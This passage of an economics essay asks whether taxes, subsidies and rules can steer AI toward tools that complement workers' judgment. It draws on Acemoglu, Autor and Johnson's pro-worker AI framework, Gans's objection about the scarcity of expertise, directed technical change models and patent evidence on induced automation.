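# Can policy steer AI toward complementing human judgment rather than replacing it?

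## What it would mean for AI to complement human judgment

Inventors choose what to work on, and economists call the result of those choices the direction of innovation. Taxes, subsidies, research grants and government purchasing can influence it, and economists have long studied how strongly. Some now propose using the same policies to steer artificial intelligence, so that more of it makes human judgment useful and less of it replaces people whose jobs depend on judgment. The proposal has sharp critics, and much of the dispute is about what the goal means.

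### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), by three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the fullest case for the idea. It begins with a hypothetical example from aircraft maintenance. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. The work requires vocational training and federal certification, or supervision by someone who has both. In the example, an airline that wants cheaper and more reliable maintenance could buy any of three AI tools.

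The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras, microphones and thermal sensors on a worker's hard hat to give the worker step-by-step instructions. Its selling point is that "any kid with a screwdriver" can now service a plane, and its developers hope to eventually replace the worker with a robot. The AMT (aviation maintenance technician) Assistant is meant for trained technicians. The technician uploads photographs, diagnostic data and notes from the aircraft bay, and the software asks further questions, recommends tests and procedures, fills in the regulatory paperwork and generates practice cases. Its successor, AMT Liftoff, helps aircraft technicians learn to maintain spacecraft, which hardly anyone has experience doing yet.

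Any of these might keep the fleet flying, but they would affect technicians very differently. An airline that uses the Automator no longer needs certified skill and has no reason to pay for it. Acemoglu and colleagues expect technicians' pay to fall even if the robots never arrive and the airline hires more people. The Assistant lets a technician attempt harder repairs, so training and experience are still valuable.

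In this literature, a task is a piece of work such as inspecting a part or filing a report, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A task is automated when a machine or program takes it over from a person. A complement is a technology that raises the value of a human contribution, and a substitute is one that lowers it. Automating one task can complement a person's work on another. The Assistant automates the paperwork, which is part of why it complements the technician's diagnostic skill. Whether a tool is a complement always depends on whose work is being considered. The Automator is a substitute for the mechanic but probably a complement to the pilot, who spends less time on the ground waiting for repairs.

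### Prediction and judgment

Much of what an experienced technician contributes is judgment. AI systems are very good at prediction, which is close to judgment but distinct from it. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines prediction as using known information to generate missing information, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent or a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Judgment, in the paper's model, means working out what each possible action would be worth in each possible situation.

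Formally, a decision maker picks an action x, and the payoff u(x, θ) depends on both the action and θ, an uncertain state of the world. A prediction is a signal s that refines the probabilities of the states from F(θ) to F(θ|s), and the best action is the one that maximises the expected payoff, ∫u(x, θ)dF(θ|s). Textbook decision theory takes u as given, but Agrawal and his co-authors assume that a person has to discover it, which takes time and effort. They call this work judgment. For example, a bank knows that it should approve honest payments and refuse fraudulent ones. When it can't tell whether a payment is honest, it also needs information that no fraud score contains, namely how much harm it does by turning away an honest customer and how much by letting a thief through.

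A small example with made-up numbers, based on Agrawal and colleagues' set-up, shows how prediction and judgment interact. A safe action always pays 5. A risky action pays either 10 or −10 in each of two equally likely states. Until somebody thinks the matter through, both payoffs are equally likely in each state, independently of the other state. A perfect forecast alone leaves the expected payoff at 5, because the decision maker knows which state is coming but not what the risky action would pay in it, and so chooses the safe action. Judgment without a forecast raises the expected payoff to 6.25, before counting the effort it takes. Judgment and a forecast together raise it to 7.5. The two are complements because the forecast adds nothing on its own but adds 1.25 once someone has done the judging. Agrawal and colleagues derive the general result provided that judgment is not too difficult.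 They also find that the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgment depends a great deal on whether the improvement lets a firm automate the decision.

Their model assumes that only people can judge, which was a reasonable simplification in 2019 but looks less reasonable now. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that older software was limited to tasks that could be reduced to rules, while current AI can also contribute to work that calls for discretion and improvisation, at least as an adviser. They still expect AI to do better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because an adviser can be useful despite making mistakes, while an autonomous system has to be nearly flawless. This argument becomes weaker as AI makes fewer errors.

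Human judgment can also move somewhere else without disappearing. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026), who helped develop the prediction model, points out that a person always chooses the objective an AI system learns to pursue, and that the people who rate a model's answers during training impose their own judgment on it. On this view, the Automator contains plenty of human judgment about aircraft repair, but that judgment comes from the developer, and nobody in the maintenance bay can argue with it. For policy questions, a slightly broader definition of judgment than the model's is more useful, namely deciding what matters and what to do when no rule or forecast settles it.

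### Pay, decisions and control

People who say they want AI to complement human judgment tend to want three things. They want human work to keep its value, which mostly means pay and demand for skill. They want better decisions. And they want people to stay in control, meaning that some person has the authority, information and practical ability to change or stop what a system does.

These aims often occur together, but one can be met without the others. Suppose a hospital pays a specialist well to review an AI system's recommendations, and the specialist approves every one. The job has kept its value, but the decisions are the same ones the system would have made alone, and the specialist's control is only nominal. Or suppose someone lets an AI agent run their personal calendar and can switch it off at any moment. They have full control, but nobody earns more for their work as a result,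 and the calendar will be worse if they override the agent at the wrong times.

The Automator does badly on pay but might do rather well on decisions. If it guided novices to better repairs than the average certified mechanic makes, passengers would have reason to want it. Novices would have some control, since they could stop work at any time, but they would lack the training to know when an instruction is wrong.

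Whether a workplace tool complements workers' judgment may depend less on its technology than on the purpose it serves. Acemoglu and colleagues describe Empowerment Companion, an assistant that a start-up built with a social enterprise employing people with disabilities in the Pacific Northwest. It prompts custodial workers through their tasks, suggests a product for a stubborn grease stain, and uses computer vision to check whether the work meets the contract. Acemoglu and colleagues compare it with Amazon Flex, the phone app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two use similar technology, but say they differ in intention. The designers of Empowerment Companion wanted to support workers' autonomy, while Flex apparently serves central monitoring. They do not know whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment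 Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

A policy can succeed on one of these aims and fail on another. A law requiring a human signature on every automated decision would create work, but quite possibly work like that of the specialist who approves everything.

### Five kinds of technology

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* defines pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". Expertise here means the know-how for particular tasks, such as welding or translating, rather than broad skills like analytical reasoning. It pays well only if it is scarce and needed for something people will pay for. For example, school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both work to prevent collisions. Guards earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, mainly because almost any able-bodied adult can learn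 the guard's job in one to three days, while a controller needs years of study and thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

With that in hand, Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories. Most of their examples come from electrical work.

| Category | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks better | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
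| Capital-augmenting: existing machines improve | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Automation: machines take over tasks | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling: less expert workers do tasks that experts did | Pulse oximeter | Up for entrants, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating: work appears that needs new expertise | Ethernet, fibre optics, occupancy sensing | Up | Up | Yes |

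A better tool can raise or lower an electrician's earnings, depending on how much the price of the work falls. If electricians install cable twice as fast but the price of installation falls by more than half, each of them earns less than before. Customers gain, and workers elsewhere may too.

Automation can also make workers' expertise obsolete. The harm depends on which tasks are automated. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but in 2023 they went on a long strike partly over AI, which threatens the skill that studios pay them for.

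New tasks work in the opposite direction. Ethernet and fibre-optic cabling created a need for people to plan, install and maintain them, and there were no existing specialists whose pay the newcomers could undercut. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) use a formal framework to show that automation always reduces labour's share of the value an economy produces, and may reduce the demand for labour even while productivity rises. New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines always raise both labour's share and the demand for labour. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 held occupational specialities that had not existed in 1940. AMT Liftoff supports new tasks of this kind because there are almost no spacecraft technicians for its trainees to compete with, though Acemoglu and colleagues concede that this might make it a rare kind of tool.

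They describe only new tasks as unambiguously good for labour, a claim that needs some qualification, most of which they supply themselves. New jobs do not necessarily require new expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and paid little for them because the necessary skills were abundant. New tasks also do not necessarily go to the people displaced by automation. After 1980, the losses fell disproportionately on production and clerical jobs, while much of the new work appeared in professional, technical and managerial occupations that often demand far more formal education. Labour as a whole gains unambiguously, but a displaced machinist may not.

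### Gans's objection

Joshua Gans, an economist who helped build the prediction and judgment model, thinks the definition of pro-worker technology contains a paradox. To meet the definition, a technology must expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable partly because few people have it. A tool that gives a capability to many more workers makes that capability less scarce, which lowers its price.

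Gans draws a comparison with his own job, teaching, which is expertise-leveling because it gives people a skill they lacked and lets them compete with those who already had it. Literate people earned a large premium when few others could read and write. Mass schooling ended that premium, but Gans does not recall anyone concluding that universal education was bad for workers. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, takes up this point and adds that a definition under which schooling has "mixed" effects is unstable.

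Some of the best evidence for Gans's premise comes from one of the economists he criticises. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compared the tasks that made up 303 American occupations in the late 1970s with those of 2018, and scored how expert each task was by how rare and specialised the words describing it are. Where automation had removed the easier tasks, pay rose and employment fell. Where it had removed the harder ones, pay fell and employment grew, because more people could do the remaining work. Accounting clerks, for example, lost routine bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018 their numbers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Stock and inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and kept the counting and stocking. Their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell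 from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the decline in accounting clerks, which is that clerks became faster and saturated the demand for bookkeeping. The broad pattern is still what one would expect if pay depends on how scarce the required expertise is. It also means that whether computers were good for an occupation depends on whether one judges by the value of its expertise or by the number of people it employs.

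Acemoglu and colleagues concede much of this about expertise-leveling. A pulse oximeter lets a medical technician read a patient's blood oxygen in moments, a job that once took one person to draw the blood, another to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The technician gains, but the others' skills become less scarce and so less valuable, unless they can move on to harder work. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the AMT Assistant would expose experienced mechanics to competition from novices, so they describe it as close to the pro-worker ideal rather than a pure case. They decline to call ride-hailing apps pro-worker, though they acknowledge that the apps helped passengers and opened work to a great many people. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, by the counts in their notes (their main text puts the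 rise at only around 60 per cent), while the drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the economy-wide average.

They also state that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" do not always mean the same thing. This answers part of the objection, since one can believe both that mass literacy was good and that it cost professional scribes their premium. But the label is still a problem, because almost everyone would call mass literacy good for workers. The policies they recommend also do not follow the label consistently. For example, they recommend loosening occupational licensing so that nurse practitioners with AI tools can do more of what doctors do. This would help patients and nurses by making medical expertise less scarce, but Gans notes that doctors may not consider it especially pro-worker.

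New tasks avoid the problem only for a while. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarizes research by Autor and three co-authors, which finds that people in newly created kinds of work earn more than similar people in established occupations. This premium shrinks as the work gets older and more people learn it. It is four times larger, and lasts longer, when the new work comes from technological change rather than from shifts in taste or demographics. So even the pay of technicians trained by AMT Liftoff would erode once its next version trained their competitors. Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate this but say that it worries them less.

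Despite this objection, spreading a skill still differs from making it unnecessary. After mass schooling, employers still needed to pay people who could read. After the Automator succeeds, nobody needs a mechanic's training, and the income that went to mechanics goes to the software's owner or to the airline and its customers. Gans himself says that he somewhat prefers technologies that raise labour's share of total income. Scarcity also has little to do with decisions or control. Widespread access to oximeters is good for patients whatever it does to phlebotomists' wages, and a population that can read is harder to control than one that relies on scribes.

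His more damaging point may be that the effects of a technology are hard to predict. An AI aid for teachers could make good teachers more effective, or it could let many more people teach adequately, which is leveling again. *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a tool can expand what workers can do, but whether their expertise becomes more valuable depends on the whole economy, because it depends on how much more people buy when something gets cheaper. Fertiliser automates none of a farmer's tasks, yet it reduced the demand for farm labour, since people do not eat much more when food is cheap. Bank teller jobs survived the cash machine, which made branches worth opening, but declined when the iPhone made branches unnecessary. Tadepalli concludes that nobody can certify a tool as worker-friendly in advance.

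*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* gives the example of More Like This, a search tool that helps examiners at the US patent office find earlier inventions relevant to an application. Whether the tool is pro-worker depends on how it changes the examiners' work. If it frees them to make deeper comparisons that they couldn't attempt before, it almost surely meets the paper's definition. If it only speeds up what they already do, it may just save labour. The paper's "tentative" conclusion is that the tool is pro-worker.

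This seems a strong argument against sorting products into approved and unapproved lists, but a weaker one against trying to shift the overall mix, because a policy can be right on average about a category even if it is wrong about many of the tools in it. In an August 2026 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, Acemoglu himself rejected the idea of a regulator that decides which AI counts as pro-worker. He gave public policy a supporting role, behind a change in what technology companies aspire to build. He also described pro-worker AI as AI that enables workers to do new or more sophisticated things. That definition avoids Gans's paradox because it leaves out the price of expertise, but it also no longer implies higher pay for anyone.

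### The choice that policy might influence

Acemoglu and colleagues describe pro-worker AI as a vision for how to use existing and emerging technologies, not a fundamentally distinct technology. Policy could try to get employers to use the same software more like Empowerment Companion and less like Flex, but employers also need developers to build suitable tools. Before an airline can choose the AMT Assistant, a developer has to give it a large record of cases from experienced technicians, a way of asking them useful questions, and realistic exercises for people still learning. A developer working on the Automator would spend the money on step-by-step instruction and robotic hands instead, and may have commercial reasons to prefer doing so. The policy question is whether taxes, grants, purchasing and legal rules can change which of these capabilities developers build, as well as how employers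 use the ones they already have.

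## How incentives decide which technologies get invented

Directed technical change is the theory that expected profit decides which kinds of technology inventors work on. If the theory is right, a government can influence what gets invented by changing which technologies are profitable, without designing products itself. Such a policy can backfire, and some ways of raising workers' pay are among the most likely to do so.

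The idea goes back at least to the British economist John Hicks, who wrote in 1932 that a change in the relative prices of inputs such as labour and capital is "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", namely the kind that saves on whatever has become expensive (quoted in Acemoglu 2010, *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*). In the 1960s Charles Kennedy and others turned this into formal models. In Kennedy's model, firms chose among possible improvements, and those that saved more labour saved less capital. But Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, points out that the models of that period relied on ad hoc rules about the direction of technology, and that the results depended heavily on which rule was used. According to Susskind (2025), in *Directed technological change*, economists then largely ignored the idea for decades and have only recently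 revived it for problems such as climate change and the effect of AI on work.

The modern version began when Acemoglu (1998) and Michael Kiley (1999) asked why new technology kept favouring educated workers even though their numbers were growing fast. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) then set out a general model in which inventors choose projects for profit.

### Experts, novices and inventors

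Suppose an economy makes its final product from two goods. Experts make one and novices make the other, each using machines designed for their own work. An inventor has to decide which group to design machines for, and will own the design and sell the machines at a markup. Profits are higher if the machines help make a good that is scarce and expensive, which is the price effect. They are also higher if many people will use the machines, which is the market size effect.

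These effects conflict when one kind of worker becomes more numerous. If a training programme doubles the number of experts, a machine for experts has twice as many potential users. But the good that experts make also becomes more plentiful, so its price falls and the machine earns less from each user. The outcome depends on how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. This is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage change in the ratio of experts to novices that employers want when their relative pay changes by one per cent. When σ is above 1, buyers switch readily to the good that has become cheaper, so prices change only a little and the market size effect is stronger. When σ is below 1, the price of the experts' good falls so far that inventors earn more from machines for novices.

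The algebra is short. Let L be the number of experts for each novice, N the stock of machine designs for experts relative to the stock for novices, p the relative price of the experts' good, and w the experts' relative pay. Leaving out constants, the relative profit from designing a machine for experts is p^(1/β) × L, where β is labour's share of the cost of making each good. The price falls as the experts' output grows, so that p = (N × L)^(−β/σ), and relative profit becomes N^(−1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ). Inventors keep moving to the more profitable side until both kinds of design pay equally well. If both are equally hard to invent, that happens when

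N = L^(σ−1).

Relative pay depends on the machines as well as on the number of workers: w = N^((σ−1)/σ) × L^(−1/σ). Putting in the long-run value of N gives

w = L^(σ−2).

The table shows what happens when the number of experts per novice doubles, at three illustrative values of σ.

| σ | Relative technology for experts | Experts' relative pay before inventors respond | Experts' relative pay after inventors respond |
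|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 0.71 | × 0.25 | × 0.35 |
| 1.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.63 | × 0.71 |
| 2.5 | × 2.83 | × 0.76 | × 1.41 |

In every row, the inventors' response raises the relative pay of the group that has grown, even at σ = 0.5, where inventors design less for experts and more for novices. When employers can't easily replace one kind of worker with the other, better machines for novices make the novices' good plentiful and the experts' good relatively expensive, which raises experts' relative pay. At σ = 2.5, the response is so strong that doubling the number of experts raises their relative pay by 41 per cent. Acemoglu used this mechanism to explain how technology could have favoured skilled workers for much of the past eighty years while their supply was rising.

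The result complicates Joshua Gans's objection that a capability loses value as more people acquire it. With technology fixed, Gans is right at every value of σ. Once inventors respond, he is still right if σ is below 2, but above 2 the larger group attracts enough new tools to more than offset its loss of scarcity. In his 2023 paper, Acemoglu estimates σ at 1.69 when he compares automation with other technologies over five-year periods, and at 1.85 over ten-year periods. Both estimates are fairly close to the threshold, but they are for machines and labour, not experts and novices, so we can't infer from them whether training more people in some kind of judgment would raise or lower its pay.

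Also, every machine in the 2002 model works alongside a person. Describing a machine that takes over a task entirely, like the robot mechanic that the Automator's developers hope for, requires a different model.

### Automation or new tasks

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models production as a row of tasks, ordered by how much better people are at them than machines. Machines do the tasks at one end and people do the rest. An inventor can automate more of the tasks people do, which moves the boundary toward the human end, or can create a new task at that end, where people have the greatest advantage. Each new task also replaces the most outdated one at the machine end.

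Automating a task is more profitable when wages are high compared with the cost of capital, because a firm saves more by replacing a worker with a machine. New tasks are more profitable when labour is cheap, because a firm then gains more from replacing an old automated task with a new one that people do. If a burst of automation reduces the demand for labour, wages fall relative to the cost of capital, automating the next task saves less, and some inventors switch to new tasks, which raises the demand for labour again. If this feedback is strong enough, the economy settles on a path where new tasks arrive about as fast as automation removes old ones, and labour keeps a stable share of income.

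The correction works through lower relative pay, so it is little comfort to the people whose pay has to fall to trigger it. It also does not always happen. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that if capital remains cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, inventors automate every task. Software that can do a person's work for very little money is the kind of capital that would lead to this.

The two models also differ in how expensive labour affects invention. In the 2002 model, a high price for the good that experts produce leads inventors to make tools for experts. In the task model, expensive experts give inventors good reason to develop technology that replaces them.

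### When scarce labour encourages invention

Economic historians have mostly argued that scarce, expensive labour encourages labour-saving technology. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that technology advanced faster in the nineteenth-century United States than in Britain because American labour was scarce and expensive, which gave manufacturers a stronger reason to install machines. Robert Allen has made a similar argument about Britain. The spinning jenny, the water frame and the carding machine all saved labour in making cotton, and they spread quickly in Britain but much more slowly in France and India, where wages were lower. Mark Elvin suggested that cheap labour explains why China abandoned a sophisticated fourteenth-century hemp-spinning wheel and never applied it to cotton.

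Acemoglu cites all three in his 2010 paper, but he also points out a difficulty with them. Scarce labour means fewer workers to use a new machine, and high wages leave firms less profit to gain from it. In most standard models of economic growth these forces dominate, so scarce labour slows technological progress.

Acemoglu's answer depends on how new technology changes the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more worker. Let output be G(L, Z, θ), where L is labour, Z is the other inputs and θ is the level of technology. He calls technology strongly labour saving if an advance lowers the marginal product of labour (∂²G/∂L∂θ < 0), and strongly labour complementary if an advance raises it. Scarcity of labour encourages technological advances in the labour-saving case and discourages them in the complementary case. This is because the relationship is symmetric. If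 a better machine makes an additional worker less useful, then losing a worker makes a better machine more useful.

In economic models where machines replace people in particular tasks, technology tends to be labour-saving, meaning that it reduces what an extra worker adds. Acemoglu thinks the technologies of the Industrial Revolution may also have been labour-saving, but he does not assume that today's are. Wages have risen greatly over the long run, which seems more natural if technology usually complements labour. But this rise could be consistent with labour-saving technology, since past inventions may have raised wages while the next one a firm considers would reduce what an extra worker adds.

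With some technical conditions, the result also applies to government-imposed wages. In a competitive labour market, a minimum wage above the market level reduces employment, so inventors respond much as they would to a smaller workforce. Total output may still fall because fewer people have jobs. Scarce or expensive labour can cause real advances only when inventions are worth more to society than to whoever pays for them, for example because other firms learn from them. If firms choose technology in perfectly competitive markets with no spillovers, they have already picked whatever gives the most output from the available workers, and a small change in response to scarcity cannot improve on that.

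In both cases, scarcity makes technology less favourable to labour than it would otherwise be, because inventors produce either more machines that replace people or fewer that help them. This is the pattern from the table in reverse.

### Raising the price of judgment

This makes it hard to protect human judgment by making it more expensive. If a repair takes $50 worth of a technician's time and a robot, once invented, could do it for $48, the $2 saving may not justify inventing the robot. If a pay floor or a stricter licensing rule then raises technicians' pay by 20 per cent, the repair costs $60 and the robot saves $12, six times as much as before. The policy helps technicians for as long as robots can't do the work, but it also gives engineers a stronger incentive to invent robots that can.

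The effect is different when pay rises because technicians get more done. Suppose instead that the AMT Assistant lets a technician complete two repairs in the time one used to take, and that pay rises by the same fifth. Each repair now costs $30 in labor. Even if the software adds $5 per repair, the airline pays $35, so the $48 robot no longer makes sense. The incentive to invent robots depends on the cost of having a person do the task, not on the person's hourly pay.

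So the difficulty mainly concerns policies that make judgment more expensive without making it more effective. Many of the simpler policies do this, including pay floors, limits on who may enter an occupation, and some rules requiring a human decision. Training more people has roughly the opposite effects. It lowers the pay of existing experts at first, which weakens the incentive to automate their work, and it gives makers of expert tools a larger market. But if the experts' work has few close substitutes, their pay may stay lower. A research grant for tools like the Assistant doesn't directly raise the price of labour, although a competitor could use the same advances in AI to make the robot cheaper too.

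The size of these effects in practice depends on how strongly inventors respond to wages, which researchers have tried to measure with patents. In theory, as *The Race between Man and Machine* describes, a fall in relative wages slows automation, so a policy that prevents the fall without raising productivity also removes this limit on automation.

### When temporary support has lasting effects

Inventors build on earlier inventions, so past work in one direction can make further work in that direction more rewarding. Economists call this path dependence. If path dependence is strong, a government might need to support a neglected kind of technology only until it catches up. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) shows when such temporary support would succeed, using clean and dirty energy as its example.

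In their model, an economy makes its final product from clean and dirty inputs, and each scientist decides every period whether to work on clean or dirty machines. A scientist who succeeds improves a machine's quality by a fixed percentage and earns the profits from it for one period. The relative profitability of clean and dirty research again depends on the price effect and the market size effect. It also depends on the existing quality of the machines in each sector, because a percentage improvement is worth more where the machines are already good.

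Suppose dirty technology starts well ahead and users can easily substitute clean inputs for dirty ones. Dirty research pays better, so all the scientists do it, which extends dirty technology's lead and makes dirty research pay even better in the next period. Without intervention, pollution grows until the environment collapses. A large enough subsidy for clean research moves the scientists to clean technology. Clean machines then improve while dirty ones do not, until clean research pays better even without the subsidy. The government can then end the subsidy, and the scientists will continue doing clean research.

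As a rough illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that dirty machines are four times as good as clean ones, and that whichever sector has the scientists improves by 10 per cent a period. Clean technology then needs about fifteen periods of support to catch up. If the government waits five periods, dirty machines will be more than six times as good, and the support will have to last about twenty periods. Growth is also slow while clean technology catches up, because the economy still relies on dirty machines that nobody is improving. Acemoglu and colleagues find that delay does more harm when clean and dirty inputs are closer substitutes.

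Their case for temporary support depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs. If α is the share of machines in the cost of making each input, temporary support is enough without permanent regulation only when ε is at least 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 when machines account for a third of the cost. If ε is between 1 and that threshold, a temporary subsidy still moves research permanently to clean technology, but growth in the rest of the economy keeps increasing the use of dirty inputs, so the government also needs permanent regulation. If ε is below 1, clean and dirty inputs are complements, and the subsidy has no lasting effect on where scientists work. Even in the favourable cases, the best policy combines a research subsidy with a carbon tax. The tax reduces pollution now, but using it to redirect research as well would require an excessively high rate.

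This may carry over to AI, because tools that assist workers and tools that replace them are often close substitutes for the employer. An airline wants planes that fly, and it could get them with either the AMT Assistant or the Automator. Such close substitution favours a lasting switch. But the climate model also assumes that progress on dirty machines does nothing for clean ones. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that better fossil fuel technology does not translate directly into better renewable energy. They also show that their results still hold with some spillovers, as long as clean research eventually depends mainly on earlier clean research.

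Path dependence seems less likely in AI because the Assistant and the Automator might both run on the same general-purpose model, so that improving the model would help both. Any path dependence would have to come from what they don't share, such as the Assistant's store of past repair cases and the experience that employers and schools gain in using it. These could be valuable enough to keep developers on the course they had started, but the advantage is probably smaller than the one fossil fuels had over solar panels.

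Acemoglu's later estimates support the same conclusion. In the model in his 2023 paper, each kind of technology can build on advances in the other, and δ measures the strength of path dependence, with 0 meaning none. Temporary support can permanently change the direction of research only if δ × σ is greater than 1. If the product is less than 1, falling prices in the more advanced sector eventually outweigh its head start, and research returns to its old balance after the support ends. Using automation patents from 66 countries, Acemoglu estimates δ at 0.23 and the product at 0.40. For clean and dirty car technology, his estimates give a product of about 0.5. These data show some path dependence, but not enough for a temporary subsidy to have a permanent effect. Taken literally, the estimates mean that a government wanting more technology that complements workers would have to keep subsidizing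 it or permanently change prices and rules.

### Why the market may choose the wrong direction

Inventors who respond to incentives don't necessarily choose badly. When a firm automates a task because a machine does it more cheaply, society usually gains resources for other uses. A case for steering therefore needs a reason why profit and social value differ. Economists have proposed several, some more convincing than others.

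The best-developed reason concerns workers who earn more than their time is worth in its next-best use. Economists call the excess a rent. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and could otherwise do work worth $17. A firm will replace the worker with software that costs $19 an hour, because that saves it $1 out of the worker's $3 rent. But society loses $2 an hour, because it spends $19 on software to replace labour whose real cost was $17.

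Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" automation for technology that is barely better than the people it replaces. Supermarket self-checkouts and automated telephone menus are common examples. Very productive automation cuts prices and raises incomes, and people spend some of the gain on things other workers make. So-so automation displaces just as many workers but creates little of this new demand, so it is more likely to reduce wages overall. A small productivity gain is still a gain, and it is not a market failure unless it is combined with a rent. In the example above, software costing $5 an hour would be worth adopting even after counting the worker's loss. The harmful cases are so-so technologies costing between $17 and $20 an hour. Taxing labour more than software widens this range.

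*Distorted Innovation* is Acemoglu's attempt to measure how far such problems distort what gets invented. Wages typically fall by about 15 per cent when people lose a job and find another, and he treats this loss as the rent. Combining it with estimates of how many jobs industrial robots eliminate, he arrives at an uncounted cost equal to about 7 per cent of the value that automation adds. If automation and other technologies earn the same markup, the socially best ratio of automation to other technology, divided by the market's ratio, is

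(1 − τ)^(σ/(1 − δσ)),

where τ is the uncounted cost. With τ = 0.07, σ = 1.69 and δ = 0.23, the result is 0.82. So the best ratio is 18 per cent lower than the one the market produces. The distortion is larger than the 7 per cent that causes it because inventors respond strongly to small differences in profit, and path dependence adds to the response. The loss to society is about 1 per cent of consumption. Using similar methods, Acemoglu finds losses of 2 to 3 per cent in energy, counting only the climate damage to the United States, and in health care a loss of 5 or 6 per cent of the value of health spending, where high markups draw research towards cures and away from prevention.

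He asks readers to treat these results with "ample caution", which is warranted. If only half of workers earn rents, the gap for automation shrinks from 18 to 9 per cent and the loss to 0.2 per cent. Other samples and statistical methods give gaps of up to 66 per cent. His assumptions that automation has an uncounted cost and that markups are equal also guarantee that the calculation will show too much automation, so the data affect only the size of the distortion. The evidence that workers lose pay when they lose jobs is much firmer than the estimate of how far this misdirects invention. The patents also cover technology only up to 2015, most of which was not AI.

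The other explanations rest on informal judgment. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that leading firms see more money in automating expertise than in creating new tasks or making workers' skills more valuable. This may well be true, but it is a failure only if the firms' profits do not reflect the benefits to everyone else. A developer that relies on selling replacements for staff might neglect a more valuable AI assistant because customers would keep more of the assistant's benefit. The 18 per cent figure does not account for this, because Acemoglu lacked better information and assumed equal markups.

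They also blame beliefs, describing the AI field as gripped by an ideology that puts building machines that exceed all human abilities above every other goal. They cite OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Acemoglu's 2023 paper makes the more modest suggestion that researchers earn more prestige for matching human performance than for building a useful tool, or that the whole industry misjudges which kind of research is more likely to succeed. Prestige plausibly matters to researchers, but it is much harder to establish whether it has led them to pursue the wrong research, since outsiders can't tell a fad from a correct bet until the results come in. Developers could reasonably answer that the pursuit of human-level performance produced the models that an AMT Assistant would use.

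Acemoglu concentrates on external costs and markups because a government can try to measure and correct for them without knowing better than inventors which projects will succeed. His estimates leave out the industry's beliefs, the effects on inequality, and the possibility that firms stay too long with an inferior technology because nobody wants to switch alone. A government that subsidised worker-friendly AI because it thought the industry's beliefs were mistaken would be claiming to know better than inventors.

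Susskind lists political and moral limitations of the theory as well as technical ones, and Acemoglu's 2023 model has some of each. In the model, a planner assigns scientists to projects for the benefit of a single representative household, so there is no lobbying for subsidies and no disagreement about whether a mechanic's pay matters more than a cheaper ticket. The model also leaves out human control. Researchers can include a worker's lost pay as an external cost because they can estimate it in dollars. They have no comparable figure for a person's ability to understand and stop what a machine is doing, and a policy that corrected every distortion Acemoglu measures could still leave everyone without that ability.

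## What wages and energy prices have done to invention

In theory, inventors try to save on whatever has become expensive. Researchers have tested this with wages, migration, ageing and fuel prices, mostly by counting patents. The prediction holds up well for machines that replace low-skilled workers, and the response is large. There is much less evidence about AI and professional work, where the effect may even run in the opposite direction from the one estimated for machinery.

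### Wages and automation patents

*Induced Automation Innovation*, by Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), gives the most direct estimate. Acemoglu used their results to calibrate his model of how far the market distorts invention. Hémous and his co-authors had to tell automation patents from other patents and find wage changes that the inventors had not caused themselves.

No set of patent technology codes picks out automation in machinery, so Hémous and colleagues searched the text of about 268,000 European applications for machinery patents for terms such as "robot", "numerical control" and "labor". For each technology category, they calculated the share of patents that contained at least one of these terms. If the share was above 48 per cent, the cut-off for the top 5 per cent of codes, they counted every patent in the category as automation, including patents whose text they did not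 have. They classified whole categories because applicants describe similar machines in very different words, which makes the combined wording of a hundred or more patents more reliable than the wording of one. As a check, they looked at American industries between 1980 and 1998 and found that routine work and labour's share of income both declined more in industries whose machinery was more automation-intensive.

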